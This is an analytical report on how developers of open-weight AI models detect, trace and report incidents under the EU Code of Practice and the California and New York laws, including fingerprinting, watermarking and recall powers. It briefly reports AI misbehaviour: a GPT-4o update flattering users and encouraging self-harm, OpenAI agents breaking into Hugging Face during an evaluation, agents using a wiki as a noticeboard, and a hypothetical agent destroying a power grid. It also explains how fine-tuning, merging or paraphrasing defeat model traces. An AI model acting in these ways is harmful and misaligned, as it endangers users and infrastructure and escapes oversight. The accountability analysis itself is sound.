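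The LAMEHUG malware came to light in July 2025, after Ukrainian officials received suspicious emails. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The malware sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service instead of carrying its own copy, so any record of those requests would have been with Hugging Face or the company running the model there. CERT-UA could identify the model without Alibaba's help, and Alibaba may have learned of the attack when the public did.

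PromptLock, which ESET announced in August 2025 as AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a false alarm. ESET found samples that somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files. In early September, researchers at New York University told the company that the samples closely resembled a prototype from their own study. As far as anyone knew, nobody had used it in a real attack. A developer that reports as soon as it reads such an announcement may have to correct its report a few days later, but waiting until the facts are clear may mean missing the deadline if the attack is real.

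The developer was not the first to discover any of these cases. Each time, outsiders could identify the model because someone had written down its name or a chatbot's output revealed it. The known cases are therefore a biased sample. If an attacker renames the model, runs it on a private server and deletes the files afterwards, the attack will probably be recorded as an ordinary cyberattack.

The same bias affects evidence about image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and works to remove them. Analysts can find many of these images without being able to tell which version of which model produced a particular one. The developer then learns that people misuse its model on a large scale, but not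 the details it would need to report an individual incident.

OpenAI could attribute the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents because it happened during an evaluation that OpenAI was running. If a stranger had run the same agent on downloaded weights, Hugging Face could still have described the break-in. But it would have had to work out which model was responsible from the traces on its own systems, and the developer would have had nothing to check them against.

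A developer that runs its own model may not be the first to notice a problem. Casper and colleagues describe how outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. Outsiders helped to identify the problem even though OpenAI had access to the conversations. Public reports are therefore useful to every developer, but a developer of open-weight models has much less to fall back on if none arrive.

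### Monitoring and privacy

People often choose open weights because nobody else can see how they use them. Tse and colleagues list local and offline use among the benefits of open release, particularly where sensitive data must stay on site. A hospital, for example, may run a model on its own server so that patients' notes never leave the building. If the developer could read those notes to look for incidents, the hospital would lose the main advantage of running its own copy.

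A hidden reporting function would also monitor the wrong people. Criminals would remove it or disconnect the machine, while hospitals and law firms might unknowingly leave it running. Intruders could also try to exploit it. These are good reasons not to monitor private copies, and the Code doesn't require developers to do so. Its example of logging refers to "privacy-preserving" techniques, and most of the other methods it lists need no access to anyone's conversations.

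A developer can read security reports, search for derivatives of its model and answer messages from the public without learning what a user such as a law firm asked the model. A host can share a count of blocked requests without sharing the requests. Privacy concerns therefore don't excuse a developer from these forms of monitoring, but lawmakers who want to protect private use have to accept that some incidents will stay hidden.

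Voluntary reports can also put users' privacy at risk. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the times and details in an incident report could help someone identify a user even if the report contains no name. In a small town, the date of a death and the name of the drug might be enough to identify the patient. The Code lets signatories redact incident reports where other EU laws require it, and a developer can limit the risk further by asking for medical details only when it needs them.

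One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could monitor a system in a secure environment with no outside connection. If a hospital runs a downloaded model in such an environment, only the hospital's staff can monitor it. The developer can help them by putting a contact address and a short list of warning signs in the folder with the weights.

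## Can an incident be traced to a particular open-weight model?

Outsiders have usually identified the open-weight model behind an incident because somebody had left its name in a file or a paper. Without such a clue, investigators have to rely on statistical tests. These can help show which model produced a text and which original model a derivative came from, but they can't show who ran the model.

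Everyone who downloads a model gets the same file, so any identifying mark in it is the same in every copy. Tse and colleagues list this as a risk of open release, because a developer can't attribute misuse to a particular source. To find the person who misused the model, the police need ordinary evidence, such as the payment for a rented server.

Which tests are possible depends on what the investigators have.

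| What investigators have | What they can do | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model's weights | Compare them with the weights of a known model | The known model's weights, which are public |
| Only the ability to send it questions | Try secret prompts, or compare its answers with a known model's | The secret prompts, or several unrelated models for comparison |
| Only some text | Look for a watermark | The developer's secret key and an unmarked copy of the model |

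A model is easiest to trace when investigators seize a drive that holds an unmodified copy. They can calculate the file's cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and compare it with the hash of the developer's released file. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. This doesn't work for derivatives, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

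### Secret prompts planted before release

A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give a particular answer to a prompt that nobody else would think of. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a low-compute way to do this for modern text generators.

The developer makes up ten secret prompts. Each contains a meaningless string of characters, drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random word fragments, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The answer to all ten is the Japanese word for hedgehog. The developer then trains the model on these ten examples mixed with fifty ordinary instructions, which keep the model from starting to produce nonsense. For a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the training takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

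The developer can later check a suspect model by sending it the secret prompts and seeing whether it answers "hedgehog". This works even if the model's owner keeps the weights private and offers only a chatbot. In the 2024 experiments, all 11 models learned the fingerprint and kept it after further fine-tuning.

Later tests were less favourable. *KinGuard* (2026) retested the method with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. The 2024 fingerprint became unreliable, and a similar one called Chain&Hash disappeared. Merging the model with another that specialised in mathematics quickly erased both. KinGuard's own fingerprint stayed close to 100% detectable in the merging tests. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that most of its models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning, and that the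 fingerprints survived compression. But each paper tested its own method, as the 2024 paper did, so these results also need independent confirmation.

An unrelated model is very unlikely to answer several strings of gibberish with "hedgehog", so false matches by chance are a minor concern. Deliberate false matches are a bigger risk. Anyone who learns the secret prompts could train them into a different model within minutes. A dishonest developer could also search for odd prompts that get a certain answer from a competitor's model, then claim to have planted them. *Instructional Fingerprinting* acknowledges that preventing false claims might require a trusted third party. A developer could deposit its prompts with that party before releasing the weights.

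Whoever runs the suspect chatbot may also see a prompt in the logs and block it, which is a good reason to plant several prompts and try them one at a time.

### Watermarks carried by the weights

A fingerprint doesn't help if the attacker has switched off the model and left only a ransom note. The note itself then has to carry a mark, such as a text watermark. This is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can detect.

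Companies that run their own models usually add the watermark in the software that picks each word. Someone running downloaded weights can use different software, so an open-weight model has to produce the watermark through its weights. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) describes and improves a method for this called GaussMark.

The developer adds a small random number to each of a chosen subset of the weights and keeps the list of these numbers as a secret key. It publishes the altered model and keeps an unaltered copy. To test a piece of text, it uses the unaltered copy to calculate how a slight increase in each chosen weight would change the text's likelihood. The results form a second list, called the gradient. If the text came from the altered model, the two lists tend to be positively correlated, because adding the random numbers made such text slightly more likely.

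The test measures this agreement with a score:

*z* = (*k* · *g*) / (*σ* × |*g*|)

Here *k* is the key and *g* is the gradient. The top line multiplies each number in the key by the matching number in the gradient and adds the results. On the bottom line, *σ* is the typical size of the random numbers (their standard deviation) and |*g*| is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

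Suppose the developer marked only three weights, with a key of (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) and a *σ* of 1, and the gradient for a suspicious text is (0.8, −0.2, 1.1). The numerator is 0.8 + 0.1 + 2.2 = 3.1. The length of the gradient is about 1.37, so *z* is about 2.25.

For text that has nothing to do with the key, *z* follows the standard bell curve, whoever wrote it. It exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time and 3.72 only 0.01% of the time, so the developer sets the false-positive rate by choosing the cut-off. The score of 2.25 narrowly misses the 1% cut-off, so the developer shouldn't claim a match at that level. Real keys contain more than ten million numbers and can give much clearer results. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a marked model's continuation of a financial news story scored 4.51, which unrelated text would reach about three times in a million. The unmarked model's continuation scored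 −0.65.

MarkTune strengthens the signal by training the marked model further, rewarding it for text with a high score while discouraging loss of quality. The table shows how often the test then detected text from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The passages were 200 tokens long (roughly 150 words), except in the second row.

| What happened to the model or the text | Share of passages detected |
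|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Passages of only 50 tokens | 41.4% |
| Compression of the weights to 8 bits each | 75.4% |
| Removal of 20% of the weights | 83.8% |
| Even merge with the unmarked model | 58.4% |
| 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning | 73.0% |
| Translation of the text into French and back | 85.8% |
| Heavy paraphrasing of the text | 25.4% |

Zhao and colleagues did not test the finished MarkTune model against full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Earlier results suggest that watermarks fail under full fine-tuning. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested several watermarks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, at a looser false-positive rate of 5%. The detection rate for GaussMark stayed at 95% or higher after compression, but full fine-tuning on general web text cut it from 99% to 48% after 500 steps and to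 29% after 2,500. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate in ordinary text was still 66%.

Merging is a common problem too, since people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found a partial solution in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. At each training step, they temporarily blend the marked model with the unmarked original and adjust the marked model so that even the blend produces marked text. For one popular merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average.

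However, it didn't solve the problem of fine-tuning. In the same experiments, fine-tuning lowered average detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject the model was fine-tuned for, and to 28–40% on other subjects. If a start-up fine-tuned a model on medical notes, the watermark would therefore probably be weakest in the medical answers, which investigators would most need to trace.

A watermark can also end up in a model that isn't a derivative. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked Llama 2 model to imitate a marked one. The test detected the watermark in 91.6% of the imitating model's passages and 98.2% of the original's. A match could therefore come from a distilled model, for which the original developer probably has no duty to report incidents.

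Watermarks could give investigators a lead on who ran a model if the developer gave each inference host a differently marked copy. If a text matched one host's key, the police would know whose logs to request. Zhao and colleagues tested text from one marked model with ten wrong keys, and each key falsely matched between 0.8% and 1.4% of the time, close to the intended 1%. But this only works for copies the developer supplies privately, and a host could always download the public version instead.

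### Ancestry tests for models without a mark

Many models have no planted mark that anyone knows of. If investigators have a suspect model's weights, they can compare them with those of possible originals, but the distance between the weights can be misleading. *Instructional Fingerprinting* found that the weights of Llemma, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama 2, were on average 189 units from Llama 2's, while those of Amber, an unrelated model, were only 145 units away.

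Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a better clue in the order of a model's processing units. Each layer contains thousands of these small units. Their order is arbitrary, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers, which influence what each unit learns to do. There is therefore no reason to expect the fiftieth unit in one model to resemble the fiftieth unit in an unrelated model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the units but not their order, so a derivative's units still line up with the original's.

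In the simplest version of the test, an investigator measures how similar the two models are, position by position. The investigator then shuffles one model's units at random and measures the similarity again, doing this 99 times. If the models are unrelated, the original order is just another random order, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar. If the investigator calls the models related only when the original order is the most similar, the false-positive rate is therefore 1%. Lower rates require more shuffles, potentially millions, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version that pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairs are in the same positions.

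Researchers tested whether 21 models with the same design as Llama 2 were related to one another. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. The tests identified Llemma as a derivative even though its makers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derived from Llama 2.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units, which would defeat these tests without affecting the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore made another test that first matches the two models' units. It can also compare models with different designs, and it identified which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one. Its false-positive rate has no mathematical guarantee, but across 141 unrelated pairs its scores were spread roughly as they should be. Every related pair they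 tried scored almost zero, which indicates a clear match.

None of these weight tests identifies a distilled model as related to the model it was distilled from, because its training started from its own random weights. If a suspect model's text carries the watermark but its weights show no relationship, distillation is a likely explanation.

Newer research tests a wider range of changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) found that two older weight-based measures became noticeably weaker for some extensively fine-tuned models, while its proposed similarity score stayed close to the maximum of 1 for all of them. This is encouraging for detecting derivatives, but a high score is useful as evidence only if unrelated models score much lower.

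Investigators who can only query a suspect model can compare its answers with those of a possible parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the two are more similar than unrelated models would be. Suppose a suspect gives the same answer as the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the same answer as the most similar unrelated model on 540. By a simple statistical test, a gap this large would occur about once in 7,000 tries if the true rates of agreement were equal. With the same percentages on only 100 prompts, it would occur about once in eight, so the investigators should ask more questions before drawing a conclusion.

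A stricter cut-off reduces false positives caused by chance, but not those caused by a poorly chosen comparison set. Independently developed models can be unusually similar, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. If the investigators' set of unrelated models includes none that are this similar, they may wrongly conclude that one model was derived from the other. Extensive fine-tuning can cause the opposite mistake by making a real derivative answer differently from its parent.

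### How strong a match should be

None of the three laws sets a numerical standard for naming the model involved in an incident. The error rates suggest that a match at the usual 1% level is enough to open an investigation but not to conclude which model was involved.

Suppose the attacker who shut down the hospital's network left a 150-word ransom note, and 50 models are equally likely to have written it. One developer tests the note for its MarkTune watermark and gets a match. The test matches 96.4% of text from that developer's model and 1% of text from any other source. Since there are 49 other candidates, the probability that this developer's model wrote the note is only about two in three.

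With a cut-off of 0.01%, Zhao and colleagues detected 80% of marked passages. A match at that level would raise the probability above 99%. The stricter test misses more marked text, but its matches are much stronger evidence.

False matches also become more likely as the number of tests grows. If a regulator checked the note against the keys of 200 unrelated models at the 1% level, it should expect about two false matches. At the 0.01% level, it should expect about one false match in every fifty such searches. A developer that reports a match should therefore also report how many texts and keys it tried.

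The EU's Code requires a developer to report an incident if it has good reason to suspect its model was involved. A single watermark match at 1% could justify telling the AI Office that the developer suspects its model wrote the note and is investigating. To state that its model was involved, the developer should have a match at 0.01% or better and some separate evidence, such as a file on the attacker's server or a host's logs. It needs the separate evidence because a watermark match doesn't distinguish the original model from a derivative or a distilled model, and shows only where the note came from. The attacker might have used a different model to break into the network.

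A regulator would also need a way to check the result, because the developer holds the key and may prefer not to find a match. If the developer deposited the key and the unmarked model with an independent laboratory before release, the laboratory could run the test itself.

### Why a missing mark proves little

Say other evidence gives a 50% probability that a certain model wrote the note, but the watermark test finds no watermark. If the attacker used an unmodified copy of the model and didn't edit the text, this result is strong evidence that the model didn't write it. The test would miss only 3.6% of unedited passages from an unmodified copy, so the probability would fall to about 3.5%.

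But an attacker has good reason to fine-tune a model, if only to remove its refusals. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning, the test missed 71% of GaussMark passages. It would also be negative for 95% of unrelated passages. A negative result would therefore lower the probability that a passage came from the model only from 50% to about 43%.

The attacker may not have to change the weights. Paraphrasing the note can hide the mark, and Tse and colleagues warn that changing how the model generates text can also get around it. Many incidents also leave little text to test. An agent that breaks into a network may leave only short commands, and a crane with missing maintenance records leaves no text. The developer may also never have planted a mark.

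A developer that finds no watermark in a text should not tell a regulator that its model was not involved. It could say that it found no match and explain how often the test would miss text of that length from a fine-tuned copy of the model.

A negative result from the suspect model's weights is more informative, because Zhu and colleagues' test missed none of their related pairs. If investigators have seized the model and the disguise-resistant version of the test finds no relationship, a developer could reasonably say that the model is probably not derived from its own. The developer would still have to consider whether the attacker used another model that the police didn't find.

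All of these error rates come from models much smaller than those the laws are mainly about. Scharff and colleagues used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, as did the merging tests in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a recent fingerprinting proposal. *AttnDiff* (2026), an ancestry test based on how models distribute their attention across a text, covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas Mistral Large 4 has a trillion. A developer that wanted to rely on such tests after an incident would have to measure the error rates before release, both on its own model and on copies it had fine-tuned, merged and compressed itself.

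## When does the reporting deadline start?

A developer that hears about an incident from someone else usually gets the facts in pieces. It may read about the damage in the news, learn a week later that an open-weight model was involved, and only then receive a test result that points to its own weights. The EU's Code and the two state laws word the start of the deadline differently, so the same news can start one deadline and not another.

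### The deadlines

The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm (Measure 9.3 in the Future of Life Institute's copy). Each state has one ordinary deadline and a shorter one for emergencies.

| Where | Type of incident | First report due within | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (Code) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
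| EU (Code) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days | The same |
| EU (Code) | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU (Code) | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | The same |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | A determination that it occurred, or learning enough facts for a reasonable belief |
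| Both states | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |

If an incident causes several kinds of harm, a signatory has to meet the shortest deadline. The Code's deadlines appear to be in calendar days, because it uses the term "business days" elsewhere. A two-day deadline could therefore start on a Friday evening and end on Sunday, so somebody has to be on duty over the weekend. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had a round-the-clock duty roster for emergencies and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

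For a provider that hasn't signed the Code, following these deadlines would be the safest way to meet the AI Act's "without undue delay".

The states' 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. In New York, a developer that gives this notice must still report to the state's office within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's wording is nearly the same, so its 15-day report is presumably still due too. However, both laws make the ordinary report "subject to" the emergency rule, which could suggest that the notice replaces the report.

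### What the developer has to know

Under the Code, the deadline runs from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", not from when they learn of the incident. *Article 73* of the AI Act is stricter for high-risk systems, giving their makers two days to report a serious infrastructure incident after becoming aware of the incident itself. If that rule applied to models, the deadline for reporting an attack on a power grid could pass before anyone knew which model the attacker had used.

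The Code is less clear about how sure a signatory must be before the deadline starts. It requires a report if the signatory can "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. On a strict reading, this suspicion also starts the deadline. Otherwise, a signatory that strongly suspected its model but never became certain would have no deadline.

On a lenient reading, the deadline starts once the signatory knows that its model was involved and suspects that the model caused the harm. For example, a developer might know that an attacker used its model to write emails, but only suspect that those emails got the attacker into the network. The strict reading is more convincing, because a recital says that signatories will interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

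New York's law has two triggers for the reporting deadline. The first is "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", according to the New York State Senate's text. The law doesn't specify who must make the determination, but it presumably means the developer, because a developer couldn't meet a deadline triggered by a finding it didn't know about. The second is learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that such an incident has occurred. A developer that has such facts can't postpone the deadline by declining to draw a conclusion from them.

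California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the section reproduced by Counsel Stack doesn't define "discovering". A strict court might decide that good evidence of an incident is enough, while a lenient one might require the developer to have confirmed it. The lenient reading is more plausible in California than in New York because California's lawmakers didn't mention reasonable belief.

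In both states, the developer also needs facts about the harm before the deadline starts. If an attack had caused $400 million in damage when the developer learned of its model's role, and the estimate passed $1 billion a month later, the deadline for reporting a catastrophe would probably start with the new estimate.

### Press reports, probable matches and old incidents

A company that runs its own model may be able to tell the authorities about an incident before the public knows about it. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their incidents in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The developer of a downloaded model will often first learn of an incident from press reports.

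A press report that an attacker used "a local model" doesn't normally start any of the deadlines, because it gives a developer no more reason to suspect its own model than hundreds of others. But if the report described an agent that only two open-weight models could run, each developer's model would have a roughly even chance of being the one used. That is arguably a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", and both developers should at least contact the victim and start checking whether their model was involved.

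A researcher's probable match is more likely to start the deadline. In the earlier ransom-note example, a watermark match gave a probability of about two in three that the developer's model wrote the note. That is probably enough under the strict reading of the Code. Under New York's law, it could also support a reasonable belief that the model was involved, although the developer would still need reason to think the incident met the law's other conditions. If the researcher names the model but provides no evidence, the developer can reasonably ask for some before treating the deadline as started. It should ask the same day, since a long delay would look like avoidance.

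Second-hand knowledge counts as much as first-hand knowledge. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which is for makers of high-risk systems, a maker should treat a severe and irreversible infrastructure disruption as a serious incident if it learns that the operator has reported the disruption under EU cybersecurity law and that the maker's system caused it. It would be odd for the Commission to ignore the same kind of information when a model provider receives it.

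A developer that first hears about an incident six months after it happened still has the full 72 hours or 15 days to report it. None of the three sets of rules exempts an incident from reporting because it is old. The Code allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", but a lack of logs is unlikely to qualify, since it is normal for developers of models with public weights.

The rules also don't say when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, becomes aware of something. A researcher's email might sit unopened for a week in the inbox a developer set up for the public. The developer would be unwise to count the deadline from the day somebody opened it, because the email's date would be easy to prove.

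### Can a developer avoid the duty by not looking?

Ignoring outside reports breaks the Code's monitoring commitments (Measures 9.1 and 3.5) but doesn't start a reporting deadline. Regulators therefore have to check the monitoring itself.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect or misleading answer, so a company that does no monitoring would risk a fine by claiming that it does.

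Other people can also tell the AI Office what a developer has overlooked. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool for people who work with model providers, and a separate channel for companies that build on a model to complain about its provider. An engineer who saw a colleague delete a researcher's warning could use the anonymous tool. A hospital that only uses a finished product has fewer options, because the general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties.

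The state laws give developers more room to avoid looking for incidents. New York's reasonable-belief trigger applies only to facts the developer has learned, not to facts it could have found. A California court could interpret "discovering" to include what a careful company would have noticed, but the section doesn't require that reading. Large developers must at least follow their published frameworks, but smaller ones face no fines for failing to report, so they have little reason to search.

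Outsiders also find it hard to tell when a company became aware of an incident. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but declined to say when.

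Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the events met the legal definition of a serious incident, so there may have been no deadline. He also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before the company spoke publicly. If a deadline did apply, outsiders could check whether OpenAI met it only if they knew when the company became aware of the events and when it reported them. A researcher who finds a problem with an open-weight model can make it easier to check when the developer became aware by writing to the developer and keeping a dated copy.

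### A grid attack, day by day

On Monday 1 March 2027, an autonomous agent disables a power grid, destroying several large transformers and causing $1.6 billion in damage. Somebody built the agent on a derivative of an open-weight frontier model. The model's original developer is subject to all three laws and has signed the Code.

On day 6, newspapers report the damage and say that the agent ran unsupervised on an unnamed open model. At 4 p.m. on day 11, a Friday, a researcher who has tested a copy of the agent's weights emails the developer to say that the agent is based on the developer's model. The developer confirms this at 4 p.m. on day 15.

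On the strict reading, the researcher's email starts the deadlines. On the lenient reading, the developer's own confirmation does.

| Report | Due on the strict reading | Due on the lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both states, if lives are at imminent risk | Day 12, Saturday 13 March, 4 p.m. | Day 16, Wednesday 17 March, 4 p.m. |
| EU, under the Code | Day 13, Sunday 14 March | Day 17, Thursday 18 March |
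| New York | Day 14, Monday 15 March, 4 p.m. | Day 18, Friday 19 March, 4 p.m. |
| California | Day 26, Saturday 27 March | Day 30, Wednesday 31 March |

If the developer waits for its own test, it will miss the strict deadlines in the EU and New York, but it will still have plenty of time in California. The lenient reading is weakest in New York, where the developer would have to argue that a named model, a test result and widely reported damage didn't support a reasonable belief. It would be safer to report by day 13 and describe the match as unconfirmed.

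The first row applies only if the developer discovers a continuing danger, such as evidence that the same agent is attacking a second grid that supplies hospitals. If the newspapers' description had matched only two models, someone could argue that the deadlines started on day 6. The reports would then be due on day 8 in the EU, day 9 in New York and day 21 in California.

The EU deadline also depends on whether the transformers were destroyed. The European Commission's draft guidance treats a disruption as irreversible if it destroys specialised equipment that isn't readily available. If the agent had only tripped switches and engineers had restored power the next morning, the two-day deadline probably wouldn't apply. The five-day deadline for cyberattacks would apply, so the report would be due on day 16 or day 20. For high-risk systems, the guidance advises makers to file an initial report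 if they still don't know after two days whether the disruption is irreversible. That advice is also sensible for model developers.

After a first report on 14 March, the developer must send the AI Office an update by 11 April and at least every four weeks after that until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. An incident can therefore be resolved while copies of the derivative are still running. But if the developer can't find any measure that reduces the risk, it may have to keep sending updates indefinitely, about 13 a year. Neither state requires these updates.

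### What the first report could say

On day 13 the developer has the researcher's email, the press coverage and whatever the grid operator has told it. It can still complete a useful report if it separates what it knows from what it has inferred.

| | Known | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | The grid failed on 1 March. The researcher's email arrived on 12 March. | The agent entered the network in late February, according to the operator's early findings. | When the attacker obtained the weights |
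| Harm | The operator has confirmed that it lost several transformers. | Damage is about $1.6 billion, according to press estimates. | Whether anyone died because of the power cut |
| Model | The researcher reports a match and has shared the test results. | The agent ran on a derivative of the developer's model. | Who made the derivative and what they changed |
| Chain of events | The operator's logs show the commands that disabled the grid. | The agent chose those commands without supervision. | The attacker's instructions and the model's other outputs |
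| Response | The developer is running its own test and expects a result on 16 March. | Other grid operators may need a warning. | Whether other copies of the agent are running |

Each inference should come with its source, so that the AI Office can judge how far to trust it. The report should also give separate dates for the incident, for when the developer first heard of it, and for when the developer had enough evidence to suspect its own model. With all three dates, the AI Office can check the deadline on either reading. The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has similar fields for when the incident occurred, when it was detected, and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable.

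The developer can use the same table for New York's shorter report, where the inferences about the damage and the lack of supervision explain why the incident qualifies. Once its own test confirms the match on day 15, the developer can file an amended report in New York and include the result in its next update to the AI Office. Its first report to California isn't due yet, so that report can include the confirmed match.

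## Can a model with public weights be withdrawn or recalled?

After reporting an incident, a developer can withdraw the weights from its own pages, but it can't recall the copies on other people's machines. The EU's AI Act still allows the Commission to ask for a withdrawal or a recall, and a developer that refuses can face a large fine.

### Who has a duty to correct?

The EU's reporting duty covers only "possible corrective measures". The duty to act comes from Article 55(1)(b), which requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, placing on the market or use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described the rules as covering a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A provider therefore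 remains responsible after publishing the weights.

This duty concerns only systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, so a serious incident doesn't always trigger it. The clinic death in the earlier example is reportable, but one missed decimal point is hardly a systemic risk. If the model missed the same error in hundreds of clinics, that might be a systemic risk.

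Signatories to the Code must address serious incidents as appropriate, which leaves the choice of measure largely to them. Özcan and colleagues explain that because open-weight models are so hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. This is sensible advice, but it gives little help to a provider that discovers a dangerous flaw after, say, 100,000 people have downloaded the weights.

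California and New York require a large frontier developer to take only the corrective action described in its safety framework. A developer that committed to taking down its official download page within 48 hours would break the law by leaving it up longer, but one that committed only to an internal review could conduct the review and leave the page up. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they have to report an incident but don't have to do anything else about it.

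California's legislators considered going a little further. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes an amendment that would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control" after a critical incident. The amendment would not have required developers to keep that ability, although SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have done so.

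The enacted law does not include the disclosure, which would have revealed little about public weights. A developer could have truthfully answered that it was able to shut down the model on its own servers, without mentioning the thousands of copies elsewhere.

The enacted law also dropped a limit that matters more for these developers. The July draft required a description of the response to incidents only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". Without that limit, on a plain reading, a large developer's framework must also cover its response to incidents involving downloaded copies, even if it has little to describe.

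### What the Commission can request

Neither state law gives an authority an express power to order a model off the market. The AI Act does. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "where necessary and appropriate" request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign providers;
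- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but it apparently has to evaluate the model before it can request a particular mitigation. The third item has no such condition, so the Commission could argue that it may request a withdrawal without an evaluation. The provider would reply that the Commission can hardly know that a withdrawal is necessary without examining the model.

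Public weights make evaluation easier because experts can download the model themselves. Article 92 allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to a model. For an open-weight model, the experts would need the provider's help only to see things that aren't public, such as unreleased versions and internal test results. The Commission has also proposed detailed rules for evaluations, which the law firm CMS says would let it require access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure.

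A case that went all the way would probably run as follows:

1. The AI Office raises its concerns in informal talks with the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks its "first tool of choice".
2. If they don't resolve the matter, the Commission formally requests information and may evaluate the model.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests any measure. If the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
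4. Otherwise, the Commission requests a measure, such as withdrawal.
5. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its response and may then fine it.

The structured dialogue is optional, so the Commission could go straight to a request in an emergency.

The European Commission can enforce an Article 93 "request" with fines. Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. For any company with less than €500 million, it is €15 million, which could exceed a small developer's annual revenue. The fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must take account of any commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice.

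The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces a passage of the Act under which the Court can review all Commission "decisions". It is less clear whether a provider could challenge a request as soon as it arrived or would have to refuse it, wait for a fine and challenge the fine.

### Use of the powers since August 2026

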